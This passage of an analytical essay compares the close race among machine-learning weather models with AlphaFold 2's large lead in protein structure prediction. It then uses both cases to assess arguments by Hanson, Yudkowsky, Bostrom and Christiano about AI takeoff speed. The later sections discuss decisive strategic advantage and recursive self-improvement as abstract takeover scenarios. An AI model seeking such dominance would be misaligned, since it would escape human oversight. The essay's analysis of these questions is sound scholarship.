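Network designs had changed more than the chips. Pathak and colleagues calculated that an earlier weather network would have needed 83 gigabytes of memory for a single training example on the 0.25-degree grid, while FourCastNet needed about 10. FourCastNet combined an image network published in 2021 with Fourier methods from 2021 and 2022. Keisler also based his network mainly on a design from 2021. Before these methods appeared, a team would have had to invent something comparable or accept a much coarser grid.

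Some of the improvements, however, didn't need new chips or new networks. Keisler considered his way of scaling the training errors one of his most important choices, and anyone could have used it in 2018. He also found that training on four-step chains throughout, which takes less memory than using twelve-step chains, gave only slightly worse results. A determined researcher might have built a somewhat weaker version of his model a year or so earlier.

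Few people were trying to build such a model. Weather centres had the data and the expertise, but they mostly used machine learning to improve the physics-based models they already had. The companies had the computing and the engineers, but most entered global forecasting only in 2022. By then the new networks were public, the larger chips were for sale and WeatherBench had defined the task. Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind could use new methods as soon as the methods appeared, which helps explain why their models arrived in the same year.

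## Why protein structure prediction had a single leader and weather did not

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one structure by experiment can take months or years, so for half a century scientists tried to calculate structures from the amino acid sequence instead. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this far more accurately than any other system. No machine-learning weather model had a comparable lead when several appeared two years later, although the two fields were alike in several ways.

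### The CASP14 contest

AlphaFold 2's lead became public at CASP14, the 14th round of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction contest. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain that John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started the contest in 1994 because some researchers who reported good predictions might have known the answers already. Every two years the organisers collect structures that experimenters have solved, or are about to solve, but have not released, and give teams only the sequences. Teams have three weeks to send in predictions, and assessors score them without knowing who made them. The targets are usually harder than a recently solved structure picked at random, according to the review *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

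In their overview of the round, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, count 97 research groups from 19 countries and more than 67,000 predictions. The main score is

$$\mathrm{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within $d$ ångströms of its true position, once the two structures are laid over each other. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.) If 50% of the atoms are within 1 Å, 70% within 2, 85% within 4 and 95% within 8, the score is 75. A random structure scores about 20, and one with the right overall shape about 50. Above 90, the organisers regard a prediction as competitive with experiment, since experiments contain errors too.

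AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* that it scored above 90 on 58 of 92 domains, the compact units into which many proteins fold. Other groups did better on only four targets.

The table gives the margin on several measures. The errors in ångströms come from DeepMind's main paper on the method, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), and leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. The TM-scores come from the review *Protein Structure Prediction* and also measure how well two shapes match, on a scale from 0 to 1. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a prediction beats the average entry.

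| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Next best group |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, backbone of the chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Average TM-score, all targets | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Average TM-score, hardest targets | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Sum of z-scores | 244.0 | 90.8 |

Backbone error is easier to interpret than the z-scores widely quoted at the time, which depend on how well the other groups did. The next best group's backbone error was about three times AlphaFold 2's.

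One of the assessors remarked that the unnamed group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues tested this using X-ray measurements of a protein whose structure they had failed to work out for almost ten years, so there was no answer to leak. Starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction, they solved the structure readily. The rivals' predictions had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be good starting points.

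The next three groups after AlphaFold 2 in the review had similar average TM-scores of 0.74, 0.71 and 0.70. In the blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher in the field, writes that the top groups usually performed about equally well. So protein scientists normally clustered as the weather teams did, and AlphaFold 2 is the exception to explain.

### How long the lead lasted

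DeepMind presented its results at an online conference around the start of December 2020 but only outlined its method. David Baker's group at the University of Washington set out to build something similar from that outline. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) describe the result, RoseTTAFold, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*. They tried many ways of passing information between parts of a network and got the best results with three parallel tracks, one for the sequence, one for the distances between amino acids and one for the coordinates in space.

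RoseTTAFold began making blind predictions on 15 May 2021 in CAMEO, a continuous test of prediction servers. This was about five and a half months after the conference and between ten months and a year after the contest itself, which ran from May to July 2020. Over the first five weeks, RoseTTAFold beat every other server in the test on 69 medium and hard targets. The RoseTTAFold paper appeared on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's paper on its method.

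RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe the two as similar, but Baek and colleagues say only that theirs approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and their comparison on the CASP14 targets shows a gap. A later replication of AlphaFold 2 nearly matched the original. *OpenProteinSet* reports scores of 73.8 for the replication and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2 on targets from the next contest, in 2022. The replication followed DeepMind's published design and used DeepMind's trained network to produce some of its training data.

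These lags are similar to those in weather, where ECMWF's first learned ensemble also came about six months after GenCast. But the gap in skill was much wider in protein prediction. On the standard five-day measure, FourCastNet's error was more than 50% larger than Pangu-Weather's, one of the wider gaps among the early weather models. In protein prediction, the runner-up's error was nearly 200% larger than the leader's.

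AlphaFold 2 was far ahead, but not for long. In 2018 AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s, so by his forecast AlphaFold 2 was most of a decade early. Baker's group then closed much of the gap in under six months. Anyone who converted Google's 12-hour advantage in weather forecasting into five years, at the traditional pace of progress, would likewise overestimate its lead. The pace of progress before a breakthrough is a poor guide to how quickly others can follow, because they then know that it can be done and roughly how.

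DeepMind's earlier lead had also faded. Its first AlphaFold won CASP13 in 2018, with the best prediction in about a third of cases. DeepMind released no code at the time, yet by 2020 other groups had clearly surpassed that version. Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues (2021) found in *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* that the second-best method of 2020 outperformed the best of 2018.

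### Open data and a public test

Protein science had open data and a public test for longer than weather forecasting did, so ERA5 and WeatherBench alone do not explain why the weather teams were so close. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures, covered around 100,000 unique proteins. Sequence databases were open too, and several CASP14 teams used the large one that DeepMind had helped to build. CASP had tested methods since 1994, 26 years before WeatherBench, and its blind targets made it the stricter test.

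Open data and a common benchmark may be necessary for many teams to compete, but they are not enough to keep those teams close in performance. Protein structure prediction had both, and one team still led. Some other difference between the two fields must explain why weather had no single leader.

### New parts or standard ones

The leading weather models were mostly adaptations of existing networks, but AlphaFold 2 needed more invention.

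Most earlier systems worked in separate stages. They lined up the sequences of related proteins from many species and looked for positions that tended to mutate together, because such positions are often in contact. A neural network turned these statistics into estimated distances between amino acids, and another program searched for a shape that fitted the distances. The estimates could be inconsistent with one another, so that no possible shape fitted them all.

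AlphaFold 2 keeps the full set of related sequences in one table and information about every pair of amino acids in another. Its central component, the Evoformer, passes information back and forth between the two tables through 48 blocks. It also pushes the pairs towards consistency. For any three amino acids A, B and C, the distances must satisfy

$$d_{AC} \le d_{AB} + d_{BC}$$

so if A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. The network updates what it knows about each pair using the two other sides of every triangle that contains it. A further module places each amino acid in space, and the whole system then runs again on its own output. Training adjusts all of this together to reduce the error in the final shape.

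Jumper and colleagues removed components of AlphaFold 2 one at a time and found that many of them contributed to its accuracy, so a rival who had thought of only one or two would have gained much less. The CASP results also suggest that DeepMind's lead came from its method. DeepMind won both CASP13 in 2018 and CASP14 in 2020, but its lead grew from moderate to enormous after it replaced its method, while the data, the contest and most of the entrants stayed similar.

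*SimpleFold* (2025) is the best evidence that the special parts are not strictly necessary. It describes a model that performs competitively on standard tests using only general-purpose transformer blocks, without the triangle updates or the table of pairs. But the same design might not have worked in 2020, before DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory had published a database of predicted structures that could serve as extra training data.

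The parts were also partly interchangeable. AlphaFold 2 has two kinds of triangle update, and a network with only one of them can still produce accurate structures. RoseTTAFold came close to its accuracy with a different arrangement. In 2020, few groups seem to have had a working combination or the experience to find one. Weather teams could succeed with a wider range of designs, several of which required only a few changes to a published network.

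### Scarce data and abundant data

The amount of training data probably made this difference larger. Huawei had some 340,000 hourly states from ERA5, each with about 70 million values. Consecutive hours are much alike, so there are fewer independent examples than states. But the same physics applies at every point on the map, so each state gives a network many examples of how air behaves. The Protein Data Bank has fewer structures, each a single object a few hundred amino acids long.

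When there is less data, more depends on what the designers build into the network. Jumper and colleagues say that their network learns "far more efficiently from the limited data" because its structure reflects the geometry of proteins. They also made more data by training a first network, using it to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, and keeping the predictions with the highest confidence scores. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of its examples from these predictions, and accuracy rose considerably.

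Scarcity alone cannot explain the lead, because all 97 groups faced it. DeepMind's network also reached high accuracy without the extra predicted structures. Sequences, unlike structures, were plentiful, and one of the databases contained 2.2 billion of them.

Hurricane forecasting partly fits the idea that scarce data favors a single leader. The archive of past storms has only about 5,000 entries, and Google's lead over other learned global models was largest in forecasting storm strength. But ECMWF matched Google's scores on past storms with two simple methods, using the same kind of records. Scarce data seems to give an advantage to the first team that works out how to use it, but it doesn't necessarily make the method hard for others to find.

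### Results every two years

Weather researchers post papers whenever they are ready. Google DeepMind was able to compare GraphCast with Pangu-Weather within weeks of Huawei's preprint. CASP announces results every two years, so a team can improve its method for a long time without rivals seeing its progress. If DeepMind had published its outline of AlphaFold 2 a year earlier, Baker's group might well have entered CASP14 with something like RoseTTAFold, and AlphaFold 2 would have won by much less.

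Rivals saw some of DeepMind's predictions early. In 2020 the CASP community pooled predictions for ten proteins of the virus that causes Covid-19, and DeepMind contributed some from a slightly earlier version of its new system. Experimenters later solved two of the structures, and DeepMind's predictions were by far the most accurate. At the time, though, only one of the many methods that researchers used to pick the best predictions chose a DeepMind entry, and for only one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that some of these methods failed because they favour agreement, and the best predictions differed from the rest.

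But a contest with a common deadline can't create a skill gap, because it scores everyone's work from the same few months. If several teams had been close, CASP14 would have shown a tie. Protein researchers also posted preprints between rounds, and CAMEO tested servers continuously. The two years between CASP13 and CASP14 gave DeepMind's rivals time to pass its first system.

How much a team discloses also matters. AlQuraishi complains that DeepMind's talk at CASP14 "barely resembled a methods talk", whereas in 2018 DeepMind had explained enough for many groups to reproduce its results. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the delay in publishing details may not have been critical, because other groups caught up quickly both times. Keeping its methods private before the contest probably helped DeepMind stay ahead more than the delay did.

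### Room for improvement

Physics-based weather forecasts were already good when the learned models arrived. Pangu-Weather's errors were about 10% lower than the IFS's, which was enough to make it a landmark. All the models also share errors in the starting state, which narrows the differences between their scores.

Protein structure prediction had much more room for improvement than weather forecasting. Progress at CASP had largely stalled from about 2002 to 2016. Deep learning then raised the best scores on the hardest targets from around 40 to just over 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised them to about 85. Simulating the physics of folding had proved impractical for even moderate-sized proteins, so the field had no counterpart to the IFS. A team with a much better method could therefore gain 25 points in one round, whereas even the best possible weather model could have been only modestly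 better than its rivals.

This explains the size of the gap in proteins well, but it doesn't explain why only one team crossed it. All 97 groups had room to improve, and they could have closed the gap a few points at a time, as AlQuraishi had expected. A strong incumbent also only partly explains why Huawei and Google DeepMind beat it within eight weeks of each other. ECMWF's forecast gave newcomers a clear target, and its physics-based system had already produced their training data and starting states.

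### Who entered

At least six well-funded organisations took up global weather forecasting with machine learning in 2022 and 2023, whereas most CASP entrants were university groups. Kryshtafovych and colleagues believe that the other participants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but were split into many competing groups. They blame this division on the way research is funded, particularly in the United States.

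A rough calculation shows how much the number of strong rivals can matter. Suppose each has a 30% chance of matching the leader within a year, independently of the others. With one such rival, the leader faces a 30% chance of company. With five, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

The 30% figure is invented, and real teams read the same papers, so their chances are not independent. Still, a field can go from usually having one leader to usually having several even if the problem stays equally hard.

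The Chinese technology company Tencent also took part in CASP14 and ran a public prediction server. For the protein that Lupas and colleagues could not solve, 12 of the 20 top-ranked groups submitted that server's answer as their best, but it scored far below AlphaFold 2. Tencent's money and engineers were not enough to bring it close to DeepMind, though one example can't show what four or five such companies would have achieved.

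### The cost of computing

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU v3 cores for about 11 days, or roughly 700 processor-days at two cores per processor. GraphCast took about 900 processor-days and Pangu-Weather over 12,000, though on different chips. DeepMind also trained the preliminary network and used five trained networks in the contest, but even six full runs would total about 4,200 processor-days, far fewer than Pangu-Weather took. The computing needed for training therefore can't alone explain why AlphaFold 2 had no equal.

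Computing power may have mattered more because of who was competing. Baek and colleagues could not fit large proteins into their processors' memory, so they trained on pieces of at most 260 amino acids. They list hardware limits among the possible reasons why RoseTTAFold fell short. *OpenProteinSet* calls the cost of training the full model from scratch prohibitive, even though the team had 44 Nvidia A100s. Huawei or Google could easily have paid it. But RoseTTAFold came close despite its hardware limits, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues say it is unclear whether DeepMind's computing was really beyond an academic group's reach.

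### One firm in both fields

DeepMind's skill in deep learning is the most popular explanation for AlphaFold 2 and must be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the company's lead was so much larger in proteins than in weather. DeepMind also built GraphCast, and Alexander Pritzel and Oriol Vinyals co-wrote both papers. With much the same talent, computing and management, the company was far ahead in protein structure prediction, arrived eight weeks after Huawei in single weather forecasts, and then led for some time in ensemble and hurricane forecasts. The size of its lead also depended on the problem and on who else was trying to solve it.

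The difference between the fields most likely had several causes. Protein structure prediction required more new design, and few of the teams that tried it had the resources to do that work. In weather forecasting, a well-equipped team could match the leading models with less invention, and several such teams entered at once. Protein prediction also had so much room for improvement that the scores showed the full size of DeepMind's advantage, while a strong existing forecasting system and shared starting data kept the weather scores close together. The biennial protein contest and the scarcity of protein data probably contributed too, as did computing costs, mainly by holding back universities.

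### Five countries in the 1950s

*The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes an earlier race in weather forecasting. In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann published the first weather forecasts made by an electronic computer. They used ENIAC, a US Army computer, and needed about 24 hours to calculate a 24-hour forecast. Their paper appeared in an open journal, and meteorologists in several countries began work on the same idea. The table shows when each country acquired a computer for this purpose and when it began regular computer forecasts.

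| Country | Computer | Regular forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | December 1953 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |
| United Kingdom | 1959 | 1965 |

The first two countries were about a year apart and the last was 11 years behind, even though all five had access to the same published method. Yang attributes the order to computers, institutions and people. Sweden built its own computer after the United States signalled that it would restrict exports. It also had Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a meteorologist who had returned from America and persuaded the air force to pay for the forecasts. Japanese researchers wrote important papers from 1950 but had no suitable computer for nine years. In Canada, the leaders of the forecasting centre did not believe in the method.

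Britain was an exception to the rule that regular forecasts began soon after a weather service got a computer. While still borrowing time on other people's machines, its weather service chose a more realistic model of the atmosphere that needed more calculation. Six years after the service bought its own computer, a new director took office and within a month announced regular forecasts, over the objections of staff who wanted up to a year more.

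When the method is public, the gaps between teams depend on what else they need. In the 1950s, teams needed a rare machine and a leader willing to pay for it. By 2022 anyone could rent a suitable processor, and the companies owned thousands. This supports the view that the number of well-equipped entrants matters, and suggests that the closeness of the learned models is not peculiar to meteorology.

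The dates depend on which milestone is chosen, as they do for the learned models. Sweden's first forecasts were for military exercises, and its civilian weather service did not start until 1961. Starting a regular service also takes longer than publishing a result. The fairest modern comparison is the ten-month gap between ECMWF's operational learned model and NOAA's, which is close to the gap between Sweden and the United States.

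### Multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus. They argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once the ideas and tools it requires exist. In 1961 Robert Merton went further, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal case and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because rivals gave up when they heard the news.

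The weather models fit this theory well, because the ideas and tools were available by 2022 and four teams produced largely independent models within a year.

Merton's argument also covers AlphaFold 2, although it looks like an exception. Its ingredients were public too. Language researchers had developed attention, other groups were already applying it to protein sequences, and after CASP13 AlQuraishi had proposed training the whole system on the final structure. Somebody else would presumably have combined them eventually, perhaps in 2022 or perhaps not until 2028. We can't use RoseTTAFold to estimate the date, because its developers had heard DeepMind's outline of AlphaFold 2. Their success shows how fast a strong group could follow.

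This also weakens the theory, because if a lone discovery counts as a multiple one that was cut short, hardly any evidence could count against it. The theory gives good reason to expect that a leader will have successors, but little help in predicting how soon. Discoveries count as multiple whether they are eight weeks or eight years apart, which is the difference between a close race and a long lead.

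### Limits of the comparison

Comparing protein structure prediction with weather forecasting cannot separate the six explanations, because the two fields differ in several ways at once. Protein structure prediction had scarcer data, fewer well-funded entrants, more need for new design and more room for improvement, so any of these will seem to explain its single leader. Comparisons within a field are more informative because they hold more constant, but there are only a few, such as DeepMind's two wins at CASP and Google's different results in single forecasts and hurricanes.

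The two cases are also not independent. The weather models came two years after AlphaFold 2, when transformers were more widely used and every large company had seen what machine learning could do for a scientific problem. The same firms might have entered protein prediction just as quickly if it had still been an open problem in 2022. AlphaFold 2 is also an obvious comparison because its lead was so unusual. In an ordinary CASP round, the top groups would have been close together, and protein prediction would have looked much like weather.

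Chance could even account for the contrast. In the 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoverers to people reaching blindly for apples on a tree, so that some apples attract several hands and some none. If the average is $\mu$ hands per apple, the probability that $k$ people find the same one is

$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

With $\mu = 1$, 37% of apples go unfound, 37% have one finder and 26% have two or more. Among those that are found, 58% have a single finder and 42% have several. Two discoveries picked at random would include one of each kind $2 \times 0.58 \times 0.42$, or 49%, of the time, so the model would often produce one field with a single leader and another with several even if the fields did not differ. But scientists don't search blindly, and the evidence on methods and entrants gives reasons to think that these two fields did differ.

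## What the case says about predictions that one AI project would lead

Writers on AI have argued since at least 2008 about whether the first project to build a very capable general AI would leave all the others far behind. Some have used Go and protein structure prediction as evidence. The weather models do not seem to have come up in this dispute, and they appeared after most of its main texts. None of these writers made forecasts about weather models, so the scoring below applies their arguments to a new case.

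### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated "foom", their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. They argued on the blog Overcoming Bias and again in person in June 2011 (Dai and Crowley, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). The foreword to their collected posts makes clear that the subject was generally intelligent AI, not programs for a single scientific task.

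Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed partly about where an AI's abilities come from. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, recalls that Hanson put less weight on "architecture", the basic design of a system, than on accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised parts built by many companies. On that view no laboratory should get far ahead, because its rivals can use the same knowledge and buy the same parts. Yudkowsky thought a better design could matter a great deal, as it seemed to have done for humans compared with chimpanzees. In a 2013 technical report he treated the number of leaders as a separate question. *New report*, which announced the technical report, lists the choice between a "local" foom in one project and a "global" one across the whole economy.

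AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, revived the argument. It learned Go only by playing against itself, and was better than any human after three days. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his side, because discarding centuries of human Go knowledge had made the program better. The program was also simple, so he thought that if nobody else could build it, Google must have had processors that others lacked, DeepMind must have had rare expertise, or both.

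Hanson replied that AI had often made fast progress on narrow tasks. He cared about how fast one system could improve compared with the rest of the world, across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He regarded AlphaGo Zero as one more simple general tool, like the standard methods for sorting lists, and expected that broad ability would need complicated combinations of many tools. He accepted that a small team working in secret could make a big advance in one product, but thought such advances were rare and most progress came in small steps.

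Hanson's view therefore implies little about any one scientific task, only that runaway leads should be uncommon across many of them. Yudkowsky's 2017 argument implies more, namely that one laboratory should sometimes build something others can't match, even if the ideas behind it are public.

### Bostrom on lags

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the leading AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it dominate the world. He looked at earlier races for strategic technologies, such as the atomic bomb, which the United States tested in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949. Based on these races, he expected that the leading project would typically be a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

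Whether a gap of that size is decisive depends on the speed of "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The leader will probably finish before anyone else starts if takeoff lasts days, but several projects will probably go through it together if it lasts decades.

A simple calculation shows how much the speed matters. Suppose two projects follow the same path eight weeks apart, and each one's abilities double every $T$ weeks. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

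$$R = 2^{8/T}$$

If abilities double once a year, the leader is 11% ahead. If they double every four weeks, it is ahead by a factor of 4, and if they double every week, by a factor of 256.

Most of the lags between the weather models were between a week and about ten months, and Google's lead in forecasting hurricane strength lasted about 14 months. All of these are within or below Bostrom's range, which supports his expectation that rivals follow fairly soon, at least for specialised tasks. But learned weather models improve by perhaps 5% in a year, so an eight-week lag puts a follower at very little disadvantage, and we can't use the case to estimate $T$ for general AI. Bostrom later argued that openness about code and science could tighten a race. This happened in weather forecasting, where ECMWF built AIFS largely from other teams' papers.

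### Christiano's gradual view

By 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano had taken up Hanson's side of the argument. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as holding the "gradualist torch", though he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Weather models have no bearing on whether takeoff will be slow in Christiano's sense, which is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

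But in discussions with Yudkowsky in late 2021, Christiano made several claims that apply to narrower fields. If many people are working on a problem and making steady progress, a giant jump should be surprising. If a problem is worth a lot of money, many people usually work on it. A new technology also tends to start out worse than the old one, so people can see it catching up and invest before it overtakes. Christiano accepted that DeepMind's Go programs had ended up roughly ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He explained this partly by how little anyone had spent on Go before a large laboratory took it up.

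Yudkowsky answered that important advances often happen where too few people are investing for their efforts to overlap. Nobody else had assigned a team of about 15, with a big company's processors, to a system like AlphaGo. He borrowed investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something people could find out but few believe in enough to pursue. He also pointed to AlphaFold 2. Its ingredients had precedents across the field, but he thought only DeepMind knew how to put them together. He read Hanson as implying that somebody else should already have had a system 90% as good, but nobody did.

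### Close rivals, after years of neglect

Neither of the obstacles that Yudkowsky suggested for AlphaGo Zero kept rivals out of weather forecasting. Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on Nvidia chips that had been on the market for years, and several companies had the necessary expertise. As with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind combined ideas that had precedents elsewhere, but this time Huawei had done something comparable eight weeks earlier.

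The case also fits Hanson's view of AI as a field in which projects share parts. All the main teams used ERA5, and most adapted published networks. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, their models built on existing human knowledge, because ERA5 incorporates the results of decades of physics-based modelling.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the importance of design, though. Six researchers at Huawei adapted a network from image recognition and competed with a system that meteorologists had been refining for decades. If specialised knowledge had to be built into each AI system by hand, newcomers could not have caught up so quickly.

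Christiano's expectation of close rivals holds up better than his expectation that valuable problems attract many people. Good forecasts were valuable long before 2022, and ECMWF researchers publicly raised the idea of replacing conventional weather models with learned ones in 2018, but few groups pursued it seriously for almost four years. During that time the idea was close to a secret in Thiel's sense, because hardly anyone with money acted on it even though the data were available. Several teams then did so in the same year, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's account, though his account gives no particular reason to expect it.

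Christiano also counts it as surprising when research produces something worth far more than it cost. The weather models were cheap to train, so they look like such a surprise, but their cost is much higher if it includes ERA5 and the observing system behind it.

Google's lead in forecasting hurricane strength does little to show whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right. Christiano expects leads in fields where few people are trying, and Yudkowsky thinks that important technologies often come from such fields. They disagree about whether the path to very capable AI will be crowded. Weather forecasting shows that a field can be neglected for years and then become crowded within months, but it doesn't show whether general AI would be neglected or crowded at the critical time. Yudkowsky also noted that crowding doesn't guarantee a close race, since the chip maker TSMC was ahead of competitors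 who were investing billions.

### Sudden compared with what?

A field can advance suddenly without any one team leading it, so predictions about the speed of progress need to be scored separately from predictions that one project would lead. AlphaGo Zero seemed to show both a sudden advance and a single leader, which makes the two easy to confuse.

Whether Pangu-Weather was a jump depends on the model it is compared with. Its error on the standard five-day measure was more than a third lower than that of FourCastNet, published only nine months earlier. It was 11% lower than that of the physics-based IFS, which forecasters were using at the time.

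The estimate that Go programs were ten years ahead of trend has a rough equivalent in weather. Huawei reported that Pangu-Weather gained 10 to 15 hours of forecast range over the IFS, and physics-based forecasting traditionally gained about 24 hours per decade. That gives

$$\frac{10\ \text{to}\ 15\ \text{hours}}{24\ \text{hours per decade}} \approx 4\ \text{to}\ 6\ \text{years}$$

of progress at once. But when ECMWF ran Pangu-Weather against the current IFS, the two were about level beyond three days on the main measures it examined. By that test the model was not ahead of the trend at all. Even the larger figure is well short of Christiano's estimate for Go.

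The order of events mostly matches his account of one technology overtaking another. Anyone reading the papers could have seen learned models approach the best physics-based forecasts in early 2022 and overtake them on most published measures by the end of the year. But he would have expected the established forecasters to invest heavily before the crossover, and they did not. ECMWF made replacing its forecast model a serious goal only afterwards.

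Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble with the same kind of comparison in November 2021. A new program, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari games from very little practice, and Yudkowsky thought the size of its improvement over DeepMind's MuZero contradicted Christiano's view. Christiano pointed out that a small academic group, not MuZero, had held the record for learning from so little practice. EfficientZero's improvement over that group's program looked more ordinary. Yudkowsky later conceded the point.

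One reader of their exchange objected more generally that Christiano's prediction depends on how one defines the field. He would predict modest improvements in a crowded, well-funded field and dramatic ones in a nearly empty field. Pangu-Weather fits both predictions, because it improved modestly on global weather forecasting, which was crowded and well funded in 2022, and dramatically on learned global forecasting, which was almost empty. If the result confirms his theory under either definition, the case is a weak test of it. For a stronger test, Christiano would have had to specify the field and the measure before the results came in.

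### Whether narrow models count

A defender of the decisive-lead argument can reply that it was never about systems like weather models, which can't design their successors. A team whose forecasts are 10% better does not build its next model any faster. Yudkowsky writes that most of his argument in the debate with Hanson concerned self-improvement and what happens when a system's output feeds back into its own design.

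In 2021 he compared this feedback to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron releases $k$ more on average, then for $k$ below 1 a single neutron leads to a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons, counting itself. The total is 10 when $k$ is 0.9 and 1,000 when $k$ is 0.999. At 1.001 it grows without limit. Two projects with almost the same technology could therefore get completely different results if only one of them had crossed the threshold. Weather models have no such feedback, so the closeness of their scores is no evidence that this can't happen.

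Supporters of that reply weaken it by using narrow systems as evidence themselves. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but still concluded from its progress that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He used AlphaFold 2 in the same way, and EfficientZero until Christiano corrected the comparison. He also argued that if general AI were going to depend on "feed-in from a big market ecology", narrow AI should already show that pattern, and Go did not. Weather forecasting does show it, since its models use shared data, shared starting states and borrowed networks, and anyone who counts Go as evidence should count weather forecasting too.

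Hanson dismissed AlphaGo Zero as a single narrow tool that could reveal little about broad systems. If he was right, his supporters can't conclude much about broad systems from a few narrow weather models either.

AlphaFold 2 supports the claim that one AI project might get far ahead of the others, because a single large lead is enough to show that such leads are possible. No number of close races, like the one among the weather models, can disprove that. But to say that one project probably would get far ahead, we need to know how often it happens, and close races count as much as large leads in working that out.

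### Choosing the case

The choice of example can decide the answer. Suppose one view holds that 70% of scientific fields have close rivals when machine learning arrives, and another puts the share at 50%. Someone starts out thinking the two views equally likely. The rule for updating is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{70\% view})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{50\% view})}$$

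If this person looks only at weather, they multiply the odds by $0.7/0.5$ and give the 70% view a probability of 58%. If they look only at AlphaFold 2, they multiply the odds by $0.3/0.5$ and the probability falls to 38%. Looking at both gives 46%, close to the starting 50%. The percentages are invented, and the cases are not really independent, but the two examples largely cancel out for any two views that differ by a similar amount.

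Each example alone would also mislead about the details. DeepMind came second in single weather forecasts, but from AlphaFold 2 one might wrongly conclude that its skill reliably puts it far ahead. One might also miss how quickly Baker's group closed much of the gap with AlphaFold 2. Google's leads in ensemble and hurricane forecasting lasted longer than the few weeks one might expect from the early weather models alone.

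Go, AlphaFold 2 and weather were not picked at random. People remember the first two because one team's lead was surprising, and weather is interesting here mainly because it differs from them. A fairer test would list scientific tasks before anyone knew who would win, then record every result, including the unsurprising ones. Christiano asked for something similar in 2021, when he objected to Yudkowsky citing past surprises as support for his views and offered to bet on future ones.
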